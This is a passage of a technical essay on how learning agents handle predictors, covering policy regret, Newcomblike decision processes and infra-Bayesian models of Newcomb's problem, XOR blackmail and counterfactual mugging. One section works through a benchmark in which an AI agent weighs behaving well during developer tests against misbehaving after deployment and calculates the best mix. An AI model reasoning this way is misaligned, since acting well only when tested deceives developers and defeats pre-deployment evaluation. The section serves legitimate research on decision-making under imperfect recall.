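The same paper shows that the conflict disappears when both players use stable no-regret algorithms, meaning ones whose choices hardly change in response to a few recent moves by the other player. Low external regret then implies low policy regret too. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 are both stable in this sense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a multiplicative-weights opponent drifts towards defection whatever the learner does, so she gains nothing by cooperating and has no policy regret about defecting. But if her opponent copies her last move, always defecting gives her no external regret and a policy regret of 1/3 a round.

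### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Policy regret is much harder to keep low than external regret. Arora and colleagues prove that for every learner there is an environment in which her policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their proof uses an environment where later losses depend only on her first move.

Let y be the act she is most likely to choose in round 1, and let p be its probability, which is at least 1/2 if there are two acts. Suppose every act has a reward of 0 in round 1. If she chooses y in that round, every act also has a reward of 0 in all later rounds. Otherwise, every act has a reward of 1 in each later round. Her expected total is (1 − p)(T − 1). Someone who always chose the other act would get T − 1, so her policy regret is at least p(T − 1), which is at least half the available reward. Her external regret is zero because all acts have the same reward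 in each round.

The learner had no way to tell which first move would be punished, because a second environment might punish the other move instead, and the two look identical before round 1. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin, her policy regret is either zero or T − 1 depending on how the coin lands, so in environments like this one policy regret partly measures luck.

A predictor can also defeat a particular algorithm without relying on the first move. In another of Arora and colleagues' examples, the adversary repeats Exp3's calculations and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will choose it. Exp3 drifts towards choosing all options with equal probability, and with two options it loses 1/2 a round. Always choosing the same option would have brought an average loss that shrinks to zero, because the adversary's copy of Exp3 would have lowered the probability of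 choosing that option.

### What a limited memory restores

The first-move environment works because the learner's first act affects the reward in every later round. Suppose instead that the reward depends only on the current act and the m acts before it. Arora and colleagues show that a simple change to an ordinary algorithm then makes average policy regret vanish. The learner divides the rounds into blocks of length τ, uses one act throughout each block, and gives the algorithm the block's average payoff as if it came from a single round. Only the payoffs in the first m rounds of a block depend on what she did before the block.

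With the predictor that looks back one round, a block of ten rounds of one-boxing yields $9,000,000 or $10,000,000, and a block of two-boxing yields $10,000 or $1,010,000, depending on how the previous block ended. These totals let the algorithm rank one-boxing higher, even though two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each round considered alone.

If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the new one is at most

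τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the distortion from earlier acts but leave fewer blocks to learn from. For Exp3 with two options, payoffs between 0 and 1, m = 1, 10,000 rounds and blocks of ten, the bound is about 2,000, or 0.2 a round. With a million rounds and blocks of 47, the bound per round falls to about 0.04. The total bound grows as T^(2/3), faster than the √T of external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* credits later work by Dekel and colleagues with showing that a learner who sees only her own payoffs cannot improve on this rate.

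An opponent with a limited memory can still be affected by a move long after it was made, because in a repeated game he remembers his own moves as well as the learner's. A player who defects whenever either side defected in the previous round needs only one round of memory, but after a single defection he will defect for ever, because each of his defections triggers the next. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers opponents whose memory fades. If the last L rounds of two histories agree, the probabilities that the opponent takes any given act after them may differ by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), for some γ below 1. With γ = 1/2 and nine matching rounds, the difference is at most about 0.1%.

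Repeated policy regret compares the learner with a larger set of policies, including ones that react to the history and change slowly over time. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move get 0.6 a round. Each has an external regret of 0.4 a round, but their average repeated policy regret goes to zero. Two learners with no external regret end up with 0.2 a round each.

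Liu and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee vanishing repeated policy regret unless the alternative changes slowly and both the alternative and the opponents have fading memory. If the opponents' strategies also change slowly, the paper's algorithm achieves it, but the number of rounds needed to bring average regret below ε grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many rounds. The fading-memory condition allows a player who copies the other side's moves with occasional errors, but not one who copies them exactly, because a single move then takes his probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.

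### When the environment responds to the present policy

A predictor that relies on the learner's past behaviour can be slow to detect a change in it, while one that reads her present policy detects the change at once. Bell and colleagues model environments with the second kind of predictor as Newcomblike decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the reward and the next state depend on the current state and act. In a Newcomblike decision process, they may also depend directly on the policy, including the probabilities of acts the agent does not take.

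Bell and colleagues study value-based learners in these environments. Such a learner estimates how much reward each act brings in each state, updates an act's estimate after taking it, and increasingly favours the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, the learner's own probability of one-boxing, and the clear box contains 5. One-boxing therefore yields 10p on average, and two-boxing yields 10p + 5. The learner's average reward is 5 + 5p, which is highest when it always one-boxes, but it learns to estimate a higher reward for two-boxing at every p. It ends up always two-boxing and gets 5, when always one-boxing would have earned it 10.

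This follows from a general theorem that a value-based learner that keeps exploring can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose acts are all best given the policy itself. If the learner's policy settles, the rewards settle too, because they depend on the policy, and the learner's estimates approach each act's true value under that policy. If the learner were still using an act worth less than another, it would discover this and move away, so the policy would not have settled. A learner that stops exploring can also settle on policies that aren't ratifiable, because it never corrects its estimates for acts it has abandoned, so it may settle on one-boxing, but only by luck.

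Restricting the choice to ratifiable policies can greatly lower the average payoff. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the first act yields 1 − 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of choosing it, and the second always yields 1 less. The best policy has p = 0.505 and averages about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy is p = 1, which yields −24.

If rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but the learner may never reach it. In a symmetrical version of Death in Damascus, the reward is 10 for escaping Death and 0 for meeting him. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 is both ratifiable and optimal, with an average reward of 5. Some learners choose the act with the highest estimated reward, except in a small share of rounds when they explore at random. Such a learner always strongly favours one city. Death goes there, the estimate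 for that city falls, and the learner switches to the other. As it explores less, its average reward approaches zero, even if it visits both cities equally often in the long run, because the predictor knows which city it currently favours.

Learners that change their probabilities gradually can do better. Bell and colleagues tested a softmax learner, which favours acts with higher estimated values more strongly as a "temperature" falls. They used a version of the problem in which going to Aleppo yields 5 even if Death is there. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, for an average of 6.67. They set the temperature in round n to n^(−α) and ran the learner at least 20,000 times for each value of α, with 5,000 rounds per run. The learner reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, and its success rate had a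 distinct kink at α = 0.5.

In other problems even gradual learners seem to cycle. Bell and colleagues let a learner play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses with the learner's own probabilities, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Both types of learner they tested, in five runs each, kept shifting between rock, paper and scissors. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the softmax learner never converges here, but have not proved it. They do prove non-convergence for a different problem with three acts, where the only ratifiable policy is the even mixture and learning pushes the policy away from it.

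In the rock-paper-scissors case, the even mixture is again the only ratifiable policy, and it averages −3, the lowest average any policy can have. A learner that always plays rock draws every round and gets 0, so failing to converge is not obviously bad here.

### Learning which policy to use

The learner could instead track how well each policy does. Bell and colleagues note that learners who assign values directly to policies usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Suppose a learner in their Newcomb problem can set p to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and treats these eleven settings as its options. The payoff depends only on the current setting, so external regret over settings equals policy regret. If payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the Exp3 bound given earlier limits this regret to at most about 0.14 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.014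 after a million.

This works only if the predictor sees and responds to the setting the learner has drawn. Exp3 draws its settings at random, and a predictor that reads the program without foreseeing the draw knows only the overall probability of one-boxing. It fills the box with that probability whichever setting comes up. The setting p = 0 then yields 5 more than p = 1, and the learner drifts back to two-boxing.

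The number of policies is another obstacle. An agent with two acts, ten states and five steps in each episode has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, policies that do not randomise. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study this problem in Markov games, where the next state depends on the acts of both the learner and an opponent. They define policy regret over T episodes as

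max_π Σₜ V(π, fₜ(π, …, π)) − Σₜ V(πₜ, fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ)).

Here V(π, μ) is the learner's expected reward in an episode when she follows π and the opponent follows μ. The function fₜ gives the opponent's policy in response to all of hers so far, including the current one. If the opponent remembers everything, policy regret can again grow in proportion to T. Even if he responds only to her current policy, and always by the same rule, she may have to try nearly every policy, because she may learn nothing from his response to one about his response to another.

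Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this problem by assuming that the opponent is consistent. If two of the learner's policies prescribe the same action in some state at some step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. Policy regret then grows only as √T. For the agent with 10¹⁵ policies, and an opponent with two acts who responds only to the present policy, the main term of the bound is about 500√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since regret cannot exceed 5 an episode, this guarantees nothing for the first 10,000 episodes, but after a million the term averages 0.5 an episode.

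They argue that a self-interested opponent has reason to be consistent. A Newcomb predictor may not be consistent, because if it fills the box at one step according to what the agent will do at the next, its behaviour in one state depends on her policy in another. In the ordinary problem the agent cannot see into the box, so one can avoid this by treating the predictor's and the agent's moves as simultaneous. This does not work if the box is transparent and the predictor fills it only if she would one-box on seeing it full.

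*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves that learners who see only part of the state can achieve the √T rate, and that no algorithm can improve on it, even against an opponent who never adapts. The learner picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable model still compatible with her data. She keeps it for a period up to twice as long as the previous one, but drops it early if the data refute the model. She ignores the first few episodes of each period to give the opponent time to adjust. If the opponent's memory of past policies fades by 10% an episode and she plans for 10,000 episodes, the theorem requires her to ignore about 100 episodes per period.

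Arora's result requires observations that reveal enough about the hidden state, and an opponent whose response varies smoothly with the learner's policy. Nozick's predictor violates the smoothness condition because it leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to randomise. An agent who one-boxes with 99.9% probability would find the box empty and would have no evidence from this that one-boxing with certainty brings a million.

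### Predictors that simulate the agent

Some predictors might forecast a choice by running a copy of the agent. If she cannot tell whether she is the copy, she faces a decision problem with imperfect recall, where a single strategy governs several choices that look the same to her. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of benchmarks for such problems, some of which model a developer who tests an AI agent in simulation before deploying it.

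Suppose a Newcomb predictor simulates the agent once and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the copy one-boxes, and suppose the copy cares about what the real agent gets. One-boxing in the simulation gains the real agent $1,000,000, while two-boxing in reality gains her $1,000. An agent who considers changing her act in either the simulation or reality, without knowing which, has to count both effects. Regret then favours one-boxing by $999,000, even though she reasons causally throughout. The value-based learners of Bell and colleagues two-box because they record only the effects of real choices.

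Tewolde and colleagues call a strategy a "causal decision theory equilibrium" if no single change of this kind would improve it. To find one, they use regret matching, which keeps a running total for each act of how much more it would have brought than the current mixture, then chooses among acts with positive totals in proportion to those totals. They tested it on 61 problems, along with other methods that improve a strategy step by step. A common variant of regret matching found the best value, or tied for it, in 70.5% of the problems, compared with 44.3% for ordinary gradient descent. It converged within the limits on time and steps in 90.2%, compared with 72.1% for gradient descent. In the largest simulation problem listed, with about four million nodes, both reached the same value, but regret matching took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45.

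These methods can still settle on a poor strategy, because a strategy that no small change improves need not be the best one. In one of the simulation problems, an agent gets 10 for misbehaving after deployment and 1 for behaving well. Beforehand the developer runs up to two tests, going ahead with each with a probability of 4/5, and an agent that misbehaves in a test gets nothing. If the agent behaves well with probability g, its expected reward is

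(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g).

The first factor is the agent's chance of being deployed and the second is its average reward if it is. The best choice is g ≈ 0.55, which yields 2.43. At g = 0 the agent gets 2, and a small increase in g lowers this, so a method that takes small steps will end at g = 0 if it starts below about 0.02. Tewolde and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which regret matching and gradient descent both converge to a strategy arbitrarily worse than the best. Finding the best strategy is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

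### Is this just expected utility?

If the learner has probabilities for the possible environments, minimising expected policy regret ranks policies in the same way as maximising expected utility. The benchmark does not depend on what she does, so the policy with the lowest expected regret is also the one with the highest expected reward. She can no longer improve her score by making the alternatives worse, but she also learns nothing from the score that she could not learn from expected reward.

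Policy regret adds a guarantee that does not depend on a prior. An agent who is certain that the opaque box is always empty will two-box every round. If the predictor in fact fills the box after every round of one-boxing, she will find it empty each time and never learn that she is losing $999,000 a round. The algorithm that works in blocks one-boxes for a while, which reveals the higher payoff. It requires neither probabilities nor information about how far back the predictor looks.

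A defender of expected utility will say that the agent's mistake is being certain that one-boxing won't be rewarded. One-boxing for one round costs her at most $1,000. With 10,000 rounds to go, it is worth trying if she thinks the chance that the predictor rewards it is more than about one in ten million. This reply is fair, but it implies that some priors are bad, and the regret guarantee holds for agents who cannot tell whether their own prior is bad.

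The guarantee requires the learner to assume that the predictor's memory is limited, or that its responses are consistent or smooth, which rules out some environments much as assigning them a prior of zero would. Policy regret is also not neutral between decision theories when a predictor has forecast the policy in advance, because its benchmark credits each policy with the contents that the predictor would have put in the box for it. Causal decision theorists will object that the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses.

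When a first mistake is permanent, only a prior can help. In the environment where round 1 determines all the rewards, a learner without a prior can do no better than toss a coin, and expects half the available reward. A learner with good reason to think that one of the two acts has a 90% probability of being safe should take it, and can expect 90% of the reward.

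## Learning from experience that one is predicted

A good prior helps an agent who faces a predictor, but Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, thinks that decision theorists have neglected how the agent forms her beliefs about the predictor. They usually tell the agent how the predictor behaves, supply a model such as a causal diagram, and ask what she should do. In a discussion under Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy objected that realistic agents have to learn everything they know. On her view, a type of model means something only if it comes with a method for learning models of that type, so nobody can judge a decision theory apart from how the agent learns the model it uses.

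### One-boxing as a cause

Kosoy's first example is Newcomb's problem played repeatedly. She claims that any reinforcement learner will end up one-boxing, because one-boxing brings the money. Such a learner treats its acts as free and looks for their effects on what it observes next, much as a causal decision theorist would. If the predictor never errs, the learner finds the million whenever it takes one box and finds the opaque box empty whenever it takes both. These observations fit a model in which one-boxing causes the money to be in the box, so the learner comes to accept that model and then one-boxes for causal reasons.

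A causal decision theorist will say that the learner has mistaken a correlation for a causal influence. The learner might discover this by watching someone fill the boxes the day before, but she can never discover it from her own choices and payoffs. Kosoy accepts that the causal relationships in the learned model are not the physical ones. Finnveden describes the same behaviour differently, and thinks that learners that don't model their environment mostly learn to do what evidential decision theory recommends.

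The claim holds if the predictor foresees the act itself, but not if the predictor reads only the agent's probabilities. In that case, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead in the agent's records, and the value-based learners described earlier end up two-boxing. Kosoy grants that this variant is harder. An agent would struggle to discover from experience that a predictor responds to her probabilities, and a model that captured this response would be complex and slow to learn.

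Chris Leong, another participant in the discussion, objected that one can use a model without believing its assumptions. A formula for the volume of a sphere may come from calculus, which treats space as infinitely divisible, but the formula is useful even if that assumption is false. Similarly, philosophers can study choice with a given model without supposing that real agents are given one. This seems right where experience could have led the agent to something like the given model, but Kosoy's complaint has more force where experience could not have done so.

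### Models that leave things out

A predictor that simulates the agent is too complex for her to simulate in return. If each of her hypotheses describes the whole world, all of them are false. Kosoy therefore lets the agent use incomplete models, which constrain some features of the environment and leave the rest unspecified. In an AXRP podcast interview, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero. An agent can learn this pattern and benefit from it even if no computer could predict the other bits.

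Formally, an incomplete model is the set of all probability distributions that satisfy the constraint. The set is convex, so any weighted average of two members is also a member. *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Kosoy on forecasting, places this approach between two familiar cases. In one, the truth is among the forecaster's hypotheses and Bayesian inference works well, and in the other the truth is not among them.

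Averaging over the set instead would give a single distribution, but that distribution would make definite predictions about the unpredictable bits. Kosoy's deeper objection is that a Bayesian can use only distributions she can compute, and is therefore wrongly certain that the world is simple enough for her to compute.

An agent with a set of distributions has no single expected payoff for an act. Kosoy's rule uses the worst one. If M(a) is the set of distributions that the model allows when the agent performs act a, the value of a is

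f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r],

where r is the reward, and the agent picks the act with the highest value. With the two levers from earlier, which pay out with probabilities of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, the values are 0.3 and 0.4, so she pulls the second. Kosoy developed the approach with Alex Appel under the name infra-Bayesianism.

Savage thought this kind of rule absurd because it can lead someone to ignore a free and reliable test. Kosoy's version does not always have this flaw, because the agent may hold several incomplete models with prior weights. The rule takes the worst case within each model and averages across the models. If "the ladder is defective" and "the ladder is sound" are separate models with weights of 20% and 80%, relying on Savage's test is worth 0.2 × (−1.45) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.43, more than the −1 from buying a new ladder. If a single model covers both possibilities,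 the agent ignores the test.

Infra-Bayesians have their own measure of regret. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, compare the agent's reward over T rounds with what the model guarantees:

T · maxₐ f(a) − E[Σₜ rₜ].

Her regret against the model is the largest value this can take in any environment that fits the model. The distribution may be a different member of the set in each round and may depend on everything she has done so far. The benchmark does not change with her behaviour, which is also true for policy regret but not for external regret.

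The benchmark can be easy to meet. Suppose the first lever pays out with a probability of 0.7 and the second with 0.4. An agent whose only model is the pair of ranges can pull the second lever forever with no regret by this measure, while her external regret is 0.3 a round. If she also has a model in which the first lever pays out at least 60% of the time, she must switch to have low regret against that model. An agent with low regret against all her models will earn, on average, roughly the highest payoff guaranteed by any of her true models, or more. Appel and Kosoy prove that such learning is possible in several settings. For T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A acts, regret grows no faster than H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors, although their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. They don't use the best act in hindsight as the benchmark, partly because regret against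 it grows exponentially with the length of the episode in some problems of this type.

### How the worst case can recommend one-boxing

The worst-case rule recommends two-boxing when applied directly to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor may have guessed anything, two-boxing guarantees $1,000, while one-boxing guarantees nothing. In Kosoy's modified model, the predictor may still guess anything, but the agent receives infinite utility if her act proves the guess wrong.

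| | Predictor guessed one-boxing | Predictor guessed two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An infinite payoff is never the worst case, so the agent plans as though the guess will be right, and she one-boxes. A perfect predictor never guesses wrong, so she never observes a case where the model predicts an infinite payoff, and nothing she observes contradicts the model. Kosoy later replaced the infinite payoff with an empty set of distributions, which represents something the model forbids. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the agent still one-boxes.

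A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* complained that the agent looks just like an evidential decision theorist who gives no credence to wrong predictions. The reply was that the two agree exactly in Newcomb's problem but differ in other cases. The recommendation to one-box also depends mostly on the model, since the same rule recommends two-boxing under a model that allows wrong guesses. Kosoy adds an account of how an agent could come to use the right model. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* points out that if a learner has this model among her hypotheses, she can achieve low regret in repeated Newcomb's problem only by converging to one-boxing. A sceptic can still ask why she should have it among her hypotheses.

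### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner would pay him. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not.

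| Owner's policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter will pay, because paying is excellent evidence that she has no termites. A causal decision theorist will refuse, because paying does not affect whether she has termites. Refusers have termites as often as payers and save $990 on average.

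The repeated problem is awkward for a simple learner. If she records what follows each response to a letter, she will find that she loses $1,000 when she pays and $1,000,000 when she refuses, so she learns to pay. Kosoy shows how an agent with incomplete models can avoid this. Let p be the probability of an infestation and c its cost, and consider two models:

- The first model has infestations occurring with probability p whatever the agent does. It is incomplete because it leaves open when letters arrive. By refusing, she can guarantee an average payoff of −pc, which is −$10,000 here.
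- In the second model, an infestation never follows a payment. This also fits everything she sees. But it too leaves open when letters arrive, and without a letter she has nothing to pay. In the worst case no letter comes and the termites do, so the model guarantees only −c, or −$1,000,000.

An agent who learns to get at least what her true models guarantee must average no less than −$10,000. Paying would bring her −$10,990, so she must refuse in nearly every round. The second model does not affect her long-run behaviour, because its guarantee is so low.

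For the first model, Kosoy describes the probability of infestation as p regardless of whether a letter has arrived. But a refuser who gets a letter always has termites, so the model fits the record only as a claim about how often infestations occur overall under each policy. Read this way, it supports her conclusion. Filling in the missing details would not justify paying either, since a complete and correct description of the blackmailer gives payers −$10,990.

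### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, agreed with Kosoy that deciding and learning are inseparable, but he doubted that her agent would handle every predictor well. The two discussed several difficult cases.

The first concerns an agent who cares little about the future. Take the predictor that fills the opaque box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round, and let γ be her discount factor, the value she now places on a dollar in the next round. One-boxing costs her $1,000 now and puts $1,000,000 in the next box. It therefore pays only if

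γ × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means that γ must exceed 0.001. This is a low bar. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year would two-box only if her encounters with the predictor were more than about 135 years apart. A slower predictor raises the bar. If it fills the box only after k consecutive rounds of one-boxing, an agent who has been two-boxing gains by changing her ways only if γᵏ exceeds 0.001. For k = 10, γ must be above about 0.5.

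Kosoy replied that an agent below the threshold should two-box, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later and one-boxing would give it less by its own standards. If it could make a commitment the predictor could see, it would take both boxes today and commit to taking one tomorrow. Demski thought this made the agent's discounting look faulty, since it would want to bind its future self to a choice that its future self will not want to make. But he agreed that two-boxing is right for a steep discounter if the predictor's first guess is fixed and only later guesses depend on the agent's choices. Kosoy added that steep discounters don't interest her much, because an agent that begins in ignorance needs a long future in which to learn. Her results concern what happens as γ approaches 1.

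Demski then asked about an agent who expects never to meet such a predictor again. She has no future reward for one-boxing, so she two-boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. If she knows in advance which encounter is the last, she may also two-box in the round before, because one-boxing there no longer earns her a full box at the end, and the same reasoning can extend to earlier rounds. This argument applies only if the predictor anticipates her choice. The copying predictor fills the last box because she one-boxed the time before, so she leaves with $1,001,000.

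In response to a similar case, Kosoy asked how the agent knows that the predictor anticipates her. If she knows because she has met many such predictors, one after another, she will have learned a model in which one-boxing fills the box, and she has as much reason to one-box in the last round as in any other. Demski accepted that learning leads to one-boxing with a perfect predictor, however steeply the agent discounts the future. His objection therefore applies mainly to an agent who has met only predictors that rely on her past behaviour and then, in the last round, meets one that does not.

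### Predictors weaker than the agent

Demski and Kosoy spent longest on a predictor with much less computing power than the agent. Demski feared that the agent would never settle on one choice. While she two-boxes, a model in which one-boxing earns more looks attractive, and once she one-boxes, a model in which two-boxing earns more looks attractive too. Kosoy thought the outcome depends on what the predictor bases its predictions on. If it learns from the agent's choices, the agent can model it completely, see that steady one-boxing will lead it to fill the box, and one-box. If it analyses only her source code, the agent will end up two-boxing.

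Kosoy also questioned whether the second kind of problem is a reasonable test. She had once joked about a "predictor" whose program is a single instruction to defect, with a code comment saying that it defects only because it knows the other player will. Nothing the other player does can change what such a program does, so a theory of choice should not be faulted for failing to make it cooperate. Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak to matter.

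Demski proposed a harder version of the problem. The agent and the predictor have each other's source code and some time to think before the first round, and the predictor is still likely to be right even though it has less computing power. Kosoy doubted that this was coherent, because an agent with far more computing power could work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no reason to. It could instead decide early in its deliberation, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. It might learn to do this by practising on smaller problems of the same kind and noticing that deciding early sometimes leads to a better result.

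Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and sketched how her agent could do it. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent in each round and succeeds unless the agent runs a program that takes too much computation to copy. The agent can then learn an incomplete model according to which the box will be full if she avoids such programs and one-boxes. This model guarantees $1,000,000. She may also learn exactly how the predictor's guess depends on the state of her program, but that model guarantees only $1,000 because it does not predict what that state will be. As in the blackmail case, the agent follows the model with the better guarantee, and so learns to be predictable. The sketch assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the first model and that the predictor cannot be exploited for more.

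### Regret about a strategy one did not follow

Demski argued that a two-boxer can imagine the one-boxing strategy and regret not having followed it, and that a proper definition of this regret would let a learner one-box. Kosoy answered that an agent who steeply discounts future rewards would get less by one-boxing, and so has no reason to regret two-boxing.

Both can be right because they imagine different predictors. If the predictor copies past choices and begins with an empty box, a steep discounter who switched to the one-boxing strategy would lose by her own standards, so she has no policy regret about two-boxing. If the predictor reads her code before the first round, the imagined one-boxer finds $1,000,000 at once, and the two-boxer's policy regret is large however steeply she discounts. A learner cannot reduce that regret by experimenting in the first round, because the predictor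 makes its forecast before she experiments. She would have to learn from similar cases, as Demski proposed, or start with a suitable prior. Demski also thought that one should judge a scheme for making commitments by whether it leads to a good regret guarantee, rather than build the commitments into the definition of regret, but he had no such definition to offer.

### Counterfactual mugging

Some problems have a rule that the agent can't observe at work. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $1,000,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 after heads. An agent who would pay expects

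0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,950,

and one who would refuse expects nothing. Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse when the time comes. The coin has already landed heads, and paying neither brings them a prize nor gives them evidence of one.

In 2019 Kosoy doubted that any agent could learn this rule from observation. The agent acts only after heads, and a prize may come only after tails, so she never sees a prize follow from what she does in that round. If she always refuses, she sees only a stranger who sometimes asks for money. Over many rounds she could try paying for a while and notice that tails had begun to bring prizes, but she would see the same thing if the predictor were rewarding her for having paid in the past. She would have learned when to pay without learning why, much as the learner in Newcomb's problem comes to think that one-boxing fills the box.

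Kosoy suggested letting the agent make commitments in advance. The agent could then commit to paying and see that prizes follow tails, then commit to refusing and see that the prizes stop. Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before she knew enough and suffer from them forever. Kosoy answered that commitments would have to expire after a finite time, perhaps one the agent chooses. Irreversible mistakes would remain a problem with or without commitments.

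Infra-Bayesianism later solved the problem without commitments. The agent's model allows the predictor to guess either that she will pay or that she will refuse, but rules out a wrong guess once the coin lands heads and she responds. If her policy is to pay, a guess that she will refuse leads to a contradiction half the time. A contradiction counts as infinitely good, so the worst case is a correct guess, which is worth $499,950. If her policy is to refuse, the worst case is also a correct guess, which is worth nothing. She therefore pays.

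She must also still want to pay after the coin has landed heads. An ordinary update would discard the tails branch and leave her comparing a loss of $100 with no loss. Infra-Bayesians instead keep a record of what the discarded branch was worth. As Aryal and colleagues explain, each element of the agent's beliefs has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and a constant b, and assigns to a payoff function f the value

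λ · E_μ[f] + b.

Suppose the predictor has guessed that she will pay. After heads, λ is 0.5 and b is $500,000, her expected gain from the tails branch. Paying is then worth 0.5 × (−$100) + $500,000 = $499,950, just as it was before the toss. If the predictor has guessed that she will refuse, b is zero and refusing is worth $0. The update preserves her original plan, so she pays.

### Which problems are fair tests

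No agent can do well in every problem. For example, a predictor might pay only agents who use a particular decision theory, and losing to it would not be evidence of irrationality. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a problem is fair if outcomes depend only on the agent's acts and not on the reasoning behind them. Her own theory needs a stronger condition, which she and Appel call pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens to the agent must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising.

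The condition fails for one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which the predictor puts in the million only if the agent would one-box on seeing it. An agent who would one-box should find the million, but in her model the predictor may wrongly guess that she would take both boxes, and leave out the million. She then never sees the full box, so her actions never contradict the guess. In the worst case she gets at most $1,000 whatever her policy, and she may learn to expect an empty box.

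Adding a little noise to the predictor's behaviour restores the right answer. Suppose the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects her to take both. If that expectation is wrong, her behaviour will eventually expose it. The chance that it goes unexposed for n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 rounds and under 1% for 500. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* proves that, with enough rounds, the best worst-case policy is to one-box on seeing the million. Kosoy also considered having the agent occasionally act at random, which has a similar effect, but thought this a little contrived.

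Kosoy is unsure whether pseudocausality is the right condition for a fair problem, but it has a rationale beyond her theory's ability to solve the problems that meet it. An agent cannot collect evidence about how the world responds to her conduct in situations that never occur. Counterfactual mugging meets the condition because the coin lands heads half the time, though in 2019, before she had this condition, Kosoy was not convinced that the problem was fair. It seems a fair test of whether an agent keeps to a plan she had reason to make, but it is an unfair test of learning if the agent meets the predictor only once and has no other evidence of how it behaves.

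### The 2026 implementation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for simple problems in which the state does not change. It stores its beliefs as a finite list of the elements described above and keeps only those that can affect a worst case. It can combine hypotheses with prior weights, as a Bayesian would, or without weights, so that only the worst one counts. In each round it calculates the worst-case expected reward of each policy on a list, which includes policies that randomise. It selects the policy with the highest result, draws an act from it, and updates its beliefs.

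They varied the predictor's accuracy from 50% to 100% in their version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the clear box and $10 in the opaque one. Their forecast formula, given earlier, yields these average rewards.

| Accuracy | Always one-boxing | Always two-boxing | Best rate of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $6.00 | 0% |
| 55% | $5.50 | $5.50 | Any |
| 75% | $7.50 | $3.50 | 100% |
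| 100% | $10.00 | $1.00 | 100% |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach found the best policies, some of which require randomising, in Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not learn the predictor's rule from experience. It does not revise its beliefs in this problem because, as they write, "there is nothing to be learned". With nothing left uncertain, the worst case is the expected reward, so comparing policies by expected reward would lead to the same choice. The experiment shows that the program can use a correct model of a predictor, but it does not test Kosoy's claim that an agent could acquire one. Testing that claim would require an agent that starts with rival hypotheses about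 how the box gets filled and chooses between them based on its rewards.

Aryal and colleagues compared its regret with that of classical learners only in problems without a predictor. With the two levers, it has a lower worst-case regret than a Bayesian whose prior favours the first lever, but no advantage over a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

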